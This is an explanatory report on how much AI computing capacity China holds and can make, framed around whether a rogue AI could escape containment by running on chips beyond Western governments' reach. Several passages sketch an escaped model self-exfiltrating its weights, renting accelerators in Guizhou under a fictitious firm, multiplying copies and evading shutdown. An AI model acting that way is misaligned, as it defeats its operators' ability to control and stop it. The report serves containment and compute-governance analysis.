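# China's AI computing capacity under its own rules, and what it means for containing a rogue AI

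## What is a separately governed pool of AI computing power, and why would a rogue AI want it?

A separately governed pool of AI computing power is a stock of AI chips subject to one government's rules and beyond the reach of other governments. The largest such pool outside the Western systems of export control and AI regulation is in China. Since 2022, about 10 percent of the world's AI computing power has ended up there, including chips made in China, compared with 72 percent in the United States, according to *AI chips*, a running summary by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI hardware. The pool matters to AI safety because it could make a rogue AI harder to contain. If an AI system escaped its operators' control, governments would want to cut off the machines it ran on, but some of those machines could be in a country whose authorities were unable or unwilling to help.

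### What the chips do

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built to do the enormous numbers of parallel multiplications and additions that AI models require. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual reference point. Huawei's Ascend family is the main Chinese counterpart.

A model is a very long list of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights. Chips run through vast amounts of text, compare the model's predictions with the actual text, and adjust the weights slightly, repeating this for weeks. Inference is the use of the finished model, when chips apply the now-fixed weights to a question or task. A leading model may take 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run, as Barnett (2026) points out in *The Closing Window*, a study of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI.

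Training and inference also strain different parts of the chip. A language model writes its answer piece by piece, and the chip has to fetch the weights from memory again for each piece. It does little arithmetic per number fetched, so its arithmetic units sit idle much of the time. Training processes many texts at once and reuses each fetched number many times. Arithmetic speed therefore tends to limit training, while inference is often limited by memory bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* draws this contrast when comparing Nvidia's chips with Huawei's. To increase bandwidth, chip designers stack high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside the processor, and HBM is the scarcest part in Chinese AI chips.

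The amount of memory matters as well as its speed. Barnett puts the weights of the top openly downloadable models at about one terabyte. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so it takes thirteen of them just to hold such a model. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, so eight are enough.

### What an H100-equivalent counts

Comparing one country's mixed stock of chips with another's takes a common unit, and the usual one is the H100-equivalent (H100e). Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, a public database, works it out like this:

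capacity in H100e = number of chips × (the chip's peak 8-bit operations per second ÷ the H100's)

Google's TPUv7 chip can do about 2.3 times as many such operations per second as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100e.

Epoch AI calls the measure an imperfect proxy, and the H200 is an example. IFP, a Washington think tank, describes that chip as essentially an H100 with more memory, so the two get nearly the same score even though the H200 is better at running large models. The difference is substantial across the world's stock of chips. Epoch AI found that 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6 times in one year, while capacity for agentic inference, meaning models working through long tasks on their own, grew 4.6 times.

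An H100e count can understate or overstate how useful Chinese chips are. By Tech Buzz China's figures, about three of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips match one of Nvidia's Blackwell generation in arithmetic. The gap in memory bandwidth is narrower. Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip, has a bit less than twice the bandwidth of the 910C, according to Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute*. The count may therefore understate how useful Huawei's chips are for inference, which is the job an escaped model would need most. But it can also overstate their usefulness, because it ignores software and the links between chips. Programs use Nvidia chips through a software layer called CUDA and Ascend chips through Huawei's own, called CANN, and moving a model from one to the other takes work. The links determine how well thousands of chips act as one machine.

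### How control of chips becomes control of models

Compute governance means steering AI by controlling or monitoring the chips and data centres it needs. The argument for it has three steps.

AI chips can be counted, and few firms make them. The five largest designers had shipped roughly 20 million by late 2025, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips*. One company, TSMC of Taiwan, fabricates nearly all the leading ones. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. Many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three manufacturers, while each of the dual-use nuclear goods that exporting states control has between 6 and 59, according to Belfield (2024) in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*. The count is incomplete,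 though, because hundreds of thousands to millions of the chips sold so far have no known owner, according to Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) in *How to Catch a GPU*. Huawei has also had its chips made through a separate supply chain since export controls cut it off from TSMC.

Training a large model takes many chips. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, which is a total, whereas an H100e is a unit of speed. An H100 at its peak does about 2 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations a second, so a single chip would need about 160 years to reach the EU's threshold. Ten thousand chips would need six days at peak speed, but more like a few weeks in practice, because chips rarely run near their peak. At around 1,000 watts per chip, a cluster of that size draws ten megawatts, not counting cooling, which makes it hard to hide.

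Whoever controls the chips can limit a model or stop it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the standard summary that computing power is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, unlike algorithms and training data. A government can block chip exports, make developers report large training runs, or make cloud companies verify who is renting their machines (know-your-customer rules, or KYC). In an emergency it can cut the power, a crude method that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes as unplugging the data centre from its main and backup supplies. The paper suggests that outsiders could confirm the shutdown from power draw or perhaps thermal images.

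This reasoning is much stronger for training than for inference. A government that watches every cluster of ten thousand chips can prevent a training run. Once the weights exist, they can be copied like any other file, and the government would have to watch every cluster of a dozen chips to keep the model from running. Even if every copy of a dangerous model were gone, Barnett thinks it could be infeasible to prove that to other states.

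### Why an escaped AI would need someone's machines

A rogue AI is a system that acts against its operators' wishes and keeps running without their permission. The 2026 International AI Safety Report defines "loss of control" more narrowly, as one or more systems operating outside anyone's control when regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) adopts this definition.

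However capable, a rogue AI would still be software and would need machines to run on. Gruetzemacher lists data centres, networks and power supplies among an AI's "survival dependencies" and bases his containment plan on cutting them off. The AI might rent machines, break into them, or find people willing to run it. If it were an open-weight model, those people could download its weights without having to steal them.

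A rogue AI could keep running on one set of chips, but each extra set could run another copy, so what it could do would grow roughly in proportion. A thousand copies could look for security holes or earn money in a thousand places. Extra chips may matter most for research. Barnett warns that models able to automate AI research could make rapid progress through inference alone, without a giant training run that others could notice, and each improvement would let the same chips accomplish more. Running copies in many places would also make the AI harder to shut down. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may lose their effect against an AI able to secure its own computing power or energy.

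An order to shut down a rogue AI works only where the authority issuing it has the power to enforce it. If the AI is running in known data centres, the engineering is fairly simple, according to Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, who split the job into finding the hardware, stopping the spread and cutting the power. They are unsure whether a shutdown across personal computers is possible at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a shutdown plan has to settle who can authorise it, as well as what to stop. Gruetzemacher's middle tier of measures, which includes closing computing clusters and cloud regions, assumes that the authorities can reach the infrastructure. If an AI has entrenched itself in several countries, he expects a response to need either coordination or a violation of another state's sovereignty.

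Suppose an American company discovers that a model in its Oregon data centre copied its own weights out overnight. The weights take up one terabyte, so the transfer took a little over two hours on a one-gigabit line. The company cuts the power in Oregon, which stops the copy there, but another is running on sixteen rented accelerators in a data centre in Guizhou, in south-west China. The account is in the name of a firm that doesn't exist, but to the operator it looks like any other paying customer. American officials know the address, but no American court can compel the operator to act. They can ask the Chinese government for help and wait, or they can attack a building on the territory of a nuclear power. Chinese officials could have the two servers unplugged within minutes, but only if they believed the Americans and preferred stopping the model to studying it.

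US officials might also disagree about what was happening. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports exercises in which players acting as senior US officials faced a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players favoured incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or the AI itself.

### Four tests for "separately governed"

A government can have one kind of power over chips without having the others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between setting the rules, enforcing them and checking that people comply. We can distinguish these powers over a pool of chips that an escaped AI might use by asking four questions.

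1. Who may buy the chips? American export controls, which forbid or license the sale of listed goods, govern which Nvidia chips may lawfully enter China, but they don't decide who there may buy Huawei's, and Huawei has overtaken Nvidia as the country's leading source of AI computing power on paper, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*.
2. Who must report? The EU's duties reach companies that offer models in Europe, and the American reporting order of 2023 lapsed when the next administration revoked it in January 2025, so a Chinese operator serving customers at home answers to Chinese regulators, chiefly the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC).
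3. Who may inspect? No agreement gives foreign inspectors the right to enter a data centre in China, and international proposals for such checks are, by Ansari's account, still concepts or in early negotiation.
4. Who may order a shutdown? Only Chinese authorities can lawfully tell an operator in China to cut the power.

An imported chip can be subject to more than one country's rules. The US government had a say over a lawfully exported Nvidia chip when it was sold, but, as Ansari observes, export controls provide no way to verify who uses the chip afterward or for what. For containment, an H100 in Shenzhen is therefore about as much under Chinese control as a Huawei Ascend.

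The tests apply to chips physically inside mainland China. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad, which American rules generally permit, as Epoch AI notes in its work on smuggling. Those chips are subject to another government's laws, and that government can send in inspectors or have the power cut.

### Denied and exposed

A separately governed pool of computing capacity still has rules, and a state that keeps foreign inspectors out may keep a rogue AI out too. Capacity is denied to a rogue AI if the AI cannot gain use of it or cannot keep it, and exposed if the AI can do both. What counts as keeping it is less clear. An AI that loses a server an hour after breaking in has kept it only briefly, but an hour may be long enough to copy itself somewhere else.

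China's separate control over its computing power makes little difference to anyone's safety if Chinese operators and officials reliably shut a rogue AI out, even though the American government can't order them to. If they don't, China's sovereignty also protects the AI by keeping foreign inspectors out.

Some machines in a pool can be denied to a rogue AI while others are exposed. A military laboratory's cluster, with vetted staff and no connection to the public internet, is denied. A half-empty commercial data centre in the same city that sells chip-hours to anyone with a working account may well be exposed. Even a small exposed share can amount to many chips. If a pool had one million H100s and 99 percent of them were denied, the remaining 10,000 could hold more than 750 copies of a one-terabyte model, at thirteen chips per copy.

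## How much AI computing capacity does China have, and where did it come from?

Mainland China held AI chips totaling roughly 1.8 million H100e at about the start of 2026, and Chinese companies rented perhaps another million abroad. Both estimates come from *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which Aqib Zakaria, an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, published in April 2026. Nobody has an exact figure, because smuggled chips don't appear in public records and the four big American cloud companies wouldn't tell ChinaTalk how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers.

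Zakaria worked from the supply side, adding up the chips by the route through which China got them.

| Route | Median (H100e) | 90% range (H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| Bought legally from foreign firms | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled in | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8 to 4.8 million |

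The first three rows are the in-country stock, which totals 1.82 million. ChinaTalk gives no range for this subtotal. Adding up the three low ends and then the three high ends gives 1.1 to 3.0 million, but the true 90 percent range is probably somewhat narrower, because all three estimates would have to be badly off in the same direction to reach either end. ChinaTalk's range for the grand total matches the same addition across all four rows, so it is probably too wide as well. The count also doesn't deduct chips that have burned out.

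### What China could buy legally

The United States changed its chip export rules three times between 2022 and 2025. Each of the first two changes stopped Nvidia from selling one set of AI chips in China, and Nvidia designed another set for that market. After the third change, it had no AI chips it could sell there.

| Legal to sell until | Chip | Number bought | H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | A100 | 198,000 | 62,000 |
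| October 2023 | A800 | 121,000 | 38,000 |
| October 2023 | H800 | 116,000 | 116,000 |
| April 2025 | H20 | 1,495,000 | 224,000 |

AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, added about 22,000 H100e over the same years.

Nvidia's A100 came out in 2020, and for two years any Chinese company could buy it. US export controls in October 2022 then restricted chips that were fast at both arithmetic and exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia slowed the links between chips, kept nearly the same arithmetic speed, and sold the modified versions as the A800 and H800. A year later, the Commerce Department restricted those too, by setting much stricter limits on arithmetic speed. Nvidia responded with the H20, which has about 15 percent of the H200's arithmetic speed but unusually high memory bandwidth.

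Because of that design, the standard H100e figure probably understates China's inference capacity by a good deal. H20s make up three quarters of the chips China bought legally but less than half of the H100e from those purchases. Yet ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than an H100 at inference. If each H20 counted as one H100, the total for legal purchases would rise from 460,000 to about 1.7 million, and the in-country stock from 1.8 million to about 3.1 million.

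The US Commerce Department began requiring a licence to export the H20 to China in April 2025 and lifted its restrictions in July. Sales didn't resume, because China then restricted H20 imports itself (Epoch AI, *Diversion and resale*, 2026). Since then, China has limited the legal flow of chips into the country at least as much as the United States has.

### The H200: licensed in Washington, held up by Beijing

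In December 2025 President Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers. One H200 has the computing power of six or seven H20s. In January 2026 a Commerce Department rule replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. The rule requires an independent laboratory in the United States to test the chips and the Chinese buyer to screen its own customers, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia's H200* (2026). The screening requirement is in effect a know-your-customer duty inside China, but Washington has no inspectors there to enforce it. China may buy at most half as many of the chips as American customers do, according to Washington Examiner's *White House approves Nvidia chip sales to China despite bipartisan concerns*. The US government also collects 25 percent through a tariff on chips that pass through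 the United States on their way from Taiwan to China.

From December 2025 through May 2026, companies applied to ship over 3.4 million chips to China, and the US Commerce Department approved 879,000, including 150,000 for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. The figures cover AMD's MI325X as well as the H200. A House of Representatives committee released them in November, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. If every approved chip had arrived, China's in-country stock would have grown by about half.

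Jeffrey Kessler, a Commerce Department official, told the committee in July that "very few" H200s had shipped. That month, Chinese officials reportedly told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could have limited numbers of the chips for training but should favour Chinese processors for inference. Total approvals were reportedly likely to stay below 200,000. The first deliveries entered China in August under import licences that Chinese officials grant case by case. The US allowance for each company was understood to be up to 100,000 chips, but most of them had to stay outside the mainland, according to James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*.

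China adopted the policy despite its firms' shortage of computing power. Reuters attributes the policy to reluctance to rely more on American technology. Orders for H200s also take business away from Huawei.

About 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong by early November, according to two unnamed people quoted in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), another Reuters report. Two weeks later Nvidia announced that it had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Colette Kress, Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter to 25 October and had no current plans to send more. She gave no reason. Nvidia also left such sales out of its forecast for the next quarter,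 according to Betz's *Nvidia halts China AI chip shipments despite US approval* (2026).

The Hong Kong figure of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with the sales figure of $2.4 billion. In late 2025, the unofficial price of an eight-chip H200 server worked out to about $35,000 per chip. At that price, $2.4 billion would buy about 70,000 chips, and 600,000 chips would cost about $21 billion. The unnamed sources may have the number wrong, or Nvidia may not have recorded most of the chips as licensed sales to China, so the 600,000 figure is uncertain.

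More is known about the chips that reached the mainland. Several large internet companies had obtained about 10,000 H200s each by November, and intermediaries had brought in small quantities by indirect routes. That suggests a total of tens of thousands of chips, which would add less than 5 percent to the stock of 1.8 million. If there really are 600,000 more in Hong Kong, they would add a third, and only Beijing's approval would be needed to bring them in.

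ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that American rules allow. The orders total over $35 billion at list price, but it's unclear how many cards Nvidia has delivered.

### Smuggled chips

Prices give a sense of how much demand legal sales leave unmet. By the end of October 2026, a dealer in mainland China could ask more than 6 million yuan for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, which the US still bars from export to China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan.

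Selling these chips breaks American law but not Chinese law, so dealers advertise them. In 2024 the *Wall Street Journal* found more than 70 distributors on online marketplaces, and the *New York Times* found nearly 100 shops claiming to have the chips in stock. One dealer described a single order of 2,000 chips. Epoch AI uses this reporting and American court cases to estimate that smugglers brought 290,000 to 1.6 million H100e into China through the end of 2025, with a median estimate of 660,000.

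A smuggled chip has to leave a lawful supply chain outside China and reach a user in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number of smuggled chips at both points.

The researchers listed every allegation of diverted or missing chips from 2024 and 2025, which together cover about 157,000 chips, or 282,000 H100e. Two cases make up nearly 90 percent of that total. In the larger one, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of sending $2.5 billion of Nvidia servers to a front company that passed most of them on to China. In the indictment, prosecutors specifically trace only $510 million of servers to China. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips. When Nvidia checked Megaspeed's sites, it found equipment equivalent to about 86,000 chips. The missing 50,000 may be in China, but nobody has shown that they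 are, and Epoch AI's model allows for the possibility that none are.

The researchers discounted these cases to allow for false or exaggerated allegations, then scaled the result up to account for undiscovered smuggling. Their central guess is that about a quarter of smuggling is discovered, with a range of 10 to 80 percent. They then ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which draws a random value for each uncertain input many thousands of times and records the spread of the results. This gave a median of 530,000 H100e and a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

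The estimate from the Chinese side multiplies the number of dealers by the number of chips each sells. For 2024 it assumes 38 to 150 dealers, each selling about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. The upper limit is higher for the months of the H20 ban, when the *Financial Times* found one reseller that had sold almost $400 million of hardware. The estimate also includes an allowance for buyers who arrange their own imports. Its median is 700,000, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. The published figure combines this estimate with the one based on court cases, which gets more weight.

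The overlap between the two ends is reassuring, but they aren't fully independent. Some of the same chips probably appear in both, and much of the evidence for both comes from the same few newspapers. The detection rate is the weakest input. Epoch AI based it partly on tax evasion and corporate fraud, where investigators are thought to catch 25 to 33 percent of cases, and the rate for chip smuggling may be quite different. At a detection rate of 10 percent, the estimated total is ten times the number of known chips, while at 80 percent it is only 1.25 times that number.

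ChinaTalk's figure of 452,000 H100e is lower than Epoch AI's mainly because the two make different assumptions about which chips were smuggled. In chips rather than H100e, the two estimates are 378,000 and 466,000. Epoch AI assumes that about half of the chips smuggled in 2025 were Blackwells, each equivalent to about 2.5 H100s. Both the Supermicro case and *Financial Times* reporting support a large Blackwell share. ChinaTalk's estimate is also very sensitive to news. Its median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e after the Supermicro case became public.

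Customs records provide evidence that doesn't depend on indictments or on dealers talking to reporters. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Smugglers have a reason to mislabel servers leaving Malaysia and much less reason to mislabel them entering China. At the prices in the Supermicro case, the $3.2 billion gap would buy about 180,000 H100e, and it covers only Malaysia. The low end of Epoch AI's range therefore looks unlikely, unless most of the Malaysian servers belong to cases already on its list. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that traces illicit trade, also found a consistent pattern of chip movement in six months of government records and thinks its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

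Smuggled chips may be hard to combine into large training clusters because Nvidia won't service them, but this is not much of an obstacle for someone who needs only a dozen chips to run one copy of a model.

### Chips made in China

Chinese-made chips are the largest part of the stock inside China, at 904,000 H100e, and Huawei accounts for over three quarters of that 904,000. ChinaTalk, using Epoch AI's data, counts about 600,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910B chips and 650,000 of the stronger 910C, which together equal about 700,000 H100e.

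Nine smaller makers have shipped about 1.2 million chips, almost as many as Huawei, but their chips are so much weaker that they add only 204,000 H100e. Alibaba's chip unit, T-Head, leads with 470,000 chips worth 70,500 H100e. Cambricon, a specialist AI chip company, is next with 170,000 chips worth 44,000 H100e. Hygon and Baidu's Kunlunxin follow with around 26,000 H100e each.

ChinaTalk is more confident in these unit counts than in its figures for smuggling or rental, because it can check the counts against company reports. It is less sure that the chips perform as advertised. H100e figures rely on the manufacturer's stated peak speed, and outsiders have had little chance to test Huawei's hardware and software at scale.

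### Does the total hold up?

A day after publishing Zakaria's count, ChinaTalk published a second estimate, Nick Corvino's *How Much Compute Does China Have? A Demand-Side Analysis*. Corvino estimated how many chips China would need to do all the AI work it appears to be doing. He and Zakaria didn't share their numbers until both had finished, and he also arrived at 2.8 million H100e.

Corvino first estimated that inference for chatbots, business software, video generation, recommendation feeds, surveillance and other uses would keep about 237,000 H100e busy around the clock. Business use is the largest item, at around 50,000, while some 300 million casual users who send a few short queries a day need only about 1,000. Chips that serve customers are idle part of the time, so he divided the total by 55 percent to get 431,000 H100e. He then added 128,000 for training, extrapolated from the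 chip-hours that DeepSeek disclosed for its V3 model, and reached a minimum of about 558,000.

The last step does most of the work. Corvino assumed that only 20 percent of all the chips China has ever bought are doing anything at a given moment, with the rest in transit, awaiting installation or in reserve:

558,000 ÷ 0.20 ≈ 2.8 million H100e

The answer is 1.9 million at 30 percent and 5.6 million at 10 percent. Corvino took the 20 percent from conversations and the range others commonly propose, so the close match with Zakaria's total is largely luck. He acknowledges that both could be wrong in ways that happen to cancel.

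The calculation also seems to count some idle time twice. The 55 percent figure already allows for inference chips that are waiting for work, and the 20 percent figure, as Corvino defines it, covers them again. If we divide only the work running at an average moment (237,000 H100e of inference plus about 34,000 of training spread over the year) by 20 percent, the total falls to about 1.4 million H100e. The demand-side estimate is good evidence that China has at least half a million H100e in use, but much weaker evidence of whether the total is nearer one million or three million.

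There is an official number too. A reader of ChinaTalk's count pointed to a March 2026 speech on the website of China's National Data Administration, which put the country's AI computing capacity at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025. That is 1,590 EFLOPS, or 1.59 × 10²¹ operations per second. What it means in H100s depends on the precision, the number of bits the chip uses for each number, because chips work faster with shorter numbers. The figure as quoted names no precision, so it's worth trying all three common ones:

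| Precision | One H100's peak speed (operations per second) | 1,590 EFLOPS equals |
|---|---|---|
| 8-bit | 1.98 × 10¹⁵ | 0.8 million H100s |
| 16-bit | 0.99 × 10¹⁵ | 1.6 million H100s |
| 32-bit | 0.067 × 10¹⁵ | 24 million H100s |

A 32-bit reading of the official figure would give China more than the roughly 20 million H100e that the leading designers had sold worldwide. An 8-bit reading would give it well under the 1.4 million H100e that it bought legally or made at home, before counting any smuggled chips. The 16-bit reading is therefore the most likely, and its result of 1.6 million H100e is within about 12 percent of ChinaTalk's figure for the stock in China. The comparison with H100e is fair because most of the chips in question, like the H100, run twice as fast with 8-bit numbers as with 16-bit ones. The check is still loose, because officials may have left out smuggled chips or included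 hardware that ChinaTalk didn't count.

Epoch AI's ownership estimate is lower, mostly because it leaves out some chips. It has Chinese companies owning just over 5 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, or about a million H100e. Its Chinese category includes only Nvidia, AMD and Huawei chips, and excludes smuggled and rented ones. Adding the omitted chips back, using ChinaTalk's medians and a world total of 20 million H100e, closes most of the gap.

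| What the count includes | H100e | Share of 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports and Huawei chips | 1.16 million | 6% |
| Adding the other Chinese makers | 1.37 million | 7% |
| Adding smuggled chips | 1.82 million | 9% |
| Adding chips rented abroad | 2.84 million | 14% |

The third row becomes 2.0 million, or 10 percent, if we use Epoch AI's higher median estimate of smuggling instead of ChinaTalk's. Epoch AI later also got 10 percent from customs and production records, which should include at least some smuggled servers because they show where chips end up, not just who bought them from Nvidia.

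These shares go out of date quickly. The computing power of the AI chips sold worldwide each quarter has been growing by a factor of about 2.5 a year, according to Epoch AI, so China would have to add computing power at the same pace to keep its share. Its share of ownership was already falling before 2026.

### Rented chips abroad

The million or so H100e that Chinese companies rent in other countries is the least certain part of the count. Zakaria simulated it from tender documents and press reports about data centres, then applied a multiplier to account for data centres that nobody has found. The biggest variable is a cluster that Oracle, the American cloud company, and ByteDance have in Johor, in southern Malaysia. Tencent and Alibaba have projects elsewhere in the region.

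If an escaped model were running on the Johor cluster, Malaysian authorities could shut it down, because the data centre is on their territory. American courts have authority over Oracle, and American export rules apply to Nvidia's chips in whatever country they are. Beijing could pressure ByteDance, the customer, but it couldn't stop Malaysia from acting.

In March 2025 Chinese engineers reportedly flew to Malaysia with hard drives full of data to train AI models on Nvidia servers there, planning to take the finished models home. Malaysia's government later said it was verifying the report, according to Fortune (2025). The episode casts doubt on ChinaTalk's view that delays over long-distance connections make the rented chips unsuitable for large training runs, since those delays hardly matter when the data are already on site. A reader who raised this objection thought China's own limits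 on sending user data abroad were the bigger barrier.

Until late 2026 the US government did little to stop such rentals. The Biden administration had written a worldwide licensing scheme, the AI Diffusion Rule, but the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it wouldn't enforce it. A year later the Commerce Department acknowledged that that decision had let Chinese firms buy high-end AI components without a licence, according to FDD (2026), a Washington think tank that favours tighter controls.

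Under a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, anyone who supplies advanced AI chips, anywhere in the world, now needs a licence if they know the chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the rule, gives the threshold as 12 million units of "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the threshold is only about 750 H100s, and a company can't avoid it by splitting the chips among linked sites. The rule also requires licences for most shipments of advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for qualifying American-owned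 buyers.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions". If the US government refuses many of them, Chinese firms could lose much of their rented capacity and need to replace it at home. The Chinese government would then have a stronger reason to let in the H200s waiting in Hong Kong. Chinese firms would end up doing more of their computing in China, where other governments can't shut it down as they can abroad.

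## How many AI chips can China make for itself?

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei is on course to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, with the computing power of roughly 880,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). Nvidia's output for the year is about 23 million H100e. Huawei's is less than 4 percent of that, or 6 percent at the high end of Epoch AI's range. Chinese factories could make the processors for many more Ascends, but they are short of the fast memory the chips need.

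Huawei's Ascend chip starts as a logic die, the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic. A factory prints dozens of dies on each silicon wafer and cuts them apart. A packaging plant joins the working dies to memory, and Huawei mounts the finished chips in servers and links the servers together.

### Logic dies

SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, makes the dies for Huawei's main 2026 chip, the Ascend 950, on a process called N+3. The process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. The difference comes from lithography, the step in which a machine projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer with light. Export controls keep ASML's extreme-ultraviolet machines out of China, so SMIC uses older deep-ultraviolet machines and needs several exposures to make the finest patterns, which slows production. JP Morgan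 analysts estimate that an Ascend takes about eight months to go from blank wafer to packaged chip, compared with three months at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*.

It also leaves more faulty dies. In 2025 Epoch AI cited reported yields (the share of dies that work) below 50 percent at SMIC and around 90 percent at TSMC. Yield depends heavily on the size of the die, because a single defect can ruin it:

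yield = e^(−defects per mm² × area in mm²)

In an example from Epoch AI, a defect density that leaves 70 percent of the dies for a 137 mm² phone chip working would leave only 12 percent of 800 mm² dies working. Huawei's previous chip, the 910C, has two dies of about 665 mm², and the 950 has two of about 400 mm². At the same defect density, the formula gives a yield of 18 percent for the 910C's dies and 35 percent for the 950's. That would explain why Huawei's roadmap replaces the 910C with a chip that has less processing power. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire says the drop may be a sign that SMIC struggles to make powerful chips in quantity.

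SMIC's wafer supply still doesn't seem to limit Huawei's chip production in 2026. At a 35 percent yield, one wafer gives about 50 good dies of the Ascend 950's size, enough for 25 chips, or 20 if packaging ruins a fifth of them, as Epoch AI assumes. At 20 chips per wafer, the 1.07 million 950s in Epoch AI's forecast would need about 4,500 wafers a month.

Estimates of how many wafers China can process at this level differ by a factor of about three, but all are well above 4,500. In *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues put SMIC's capacity at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of 2025, 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027, and call these figures conservative. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts the whole country's output at fewer than 20,000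 wafers a month. The estimates may differ partly because one measures capacity and the other actual output. SMIC also has to make phone chips and other companies' AI chips, and the 35 percent yield is only an illustration. If the true yield were half that, Huawei would need 9,000 wafers a month, a large part of the lower estimate.

China plans to make many more chips. Nikkei's sources say the goal is 100,000 wafers a month within one to two years, and some mention another 500,000 by 2030. Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, can reportedly make 7-nanometre chips too and should reach several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026, according to heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production*. Huawei is building its own factories. Patel and colleagues report that it spent $7.3 billion on chipmaking machines in 2024, which made it the world's fourth-largest buyer.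 Two years earlier it had bought almost none.

Those purchases show how loose the controls on chipmaking machines are. The ban on extreme-ultraviolet machines is firm, but Patel and colleagues point out that ASML can still sell China the NXT:1980, a deep-ultraviolet machine good enough for 7-nanometre chips. Japan and the Netherlands often match a new American control six months late or never, and Chinese companies use the delay to order years' worth of equipment. A bipartisan bill in the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion of its sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). The servicing ban could matter more than the sales ban in the short run, since it would affect machines that SMIC already has. Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*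 (2026) reports that the Dutch government objects to the bill applying to a Dutch company.

### The dies that came from Taiwan

Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 is a poor guide to what China can make, because TSMC made many of the dies. Export controls had cut Huawei off from TSMC, but it got around them by buying about $500 million of 7-nanometre wafers through Sophgo, another Chinese company. Patel and colleagues count more than 2.9 million Ascend dies from TSMC, enough for 1.45 million 910Cs at two dies each. TSMC says it followed the rules. It stopped supplying Sophgo and reported the matter to the authorities.

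Engineers who took apart one of Huawei's 910C chips found TSMC logic dies and Korean memory inside. McGuire thinks it possible that SMIC made few or none of the 910B and 910C dies. Patel and colleagues think SMIC made a larger share, but say Huawei's output would have been much lower without the TSMC dies. In September 2025, they expected the supply of those dies to run out within nine months.

### Memory

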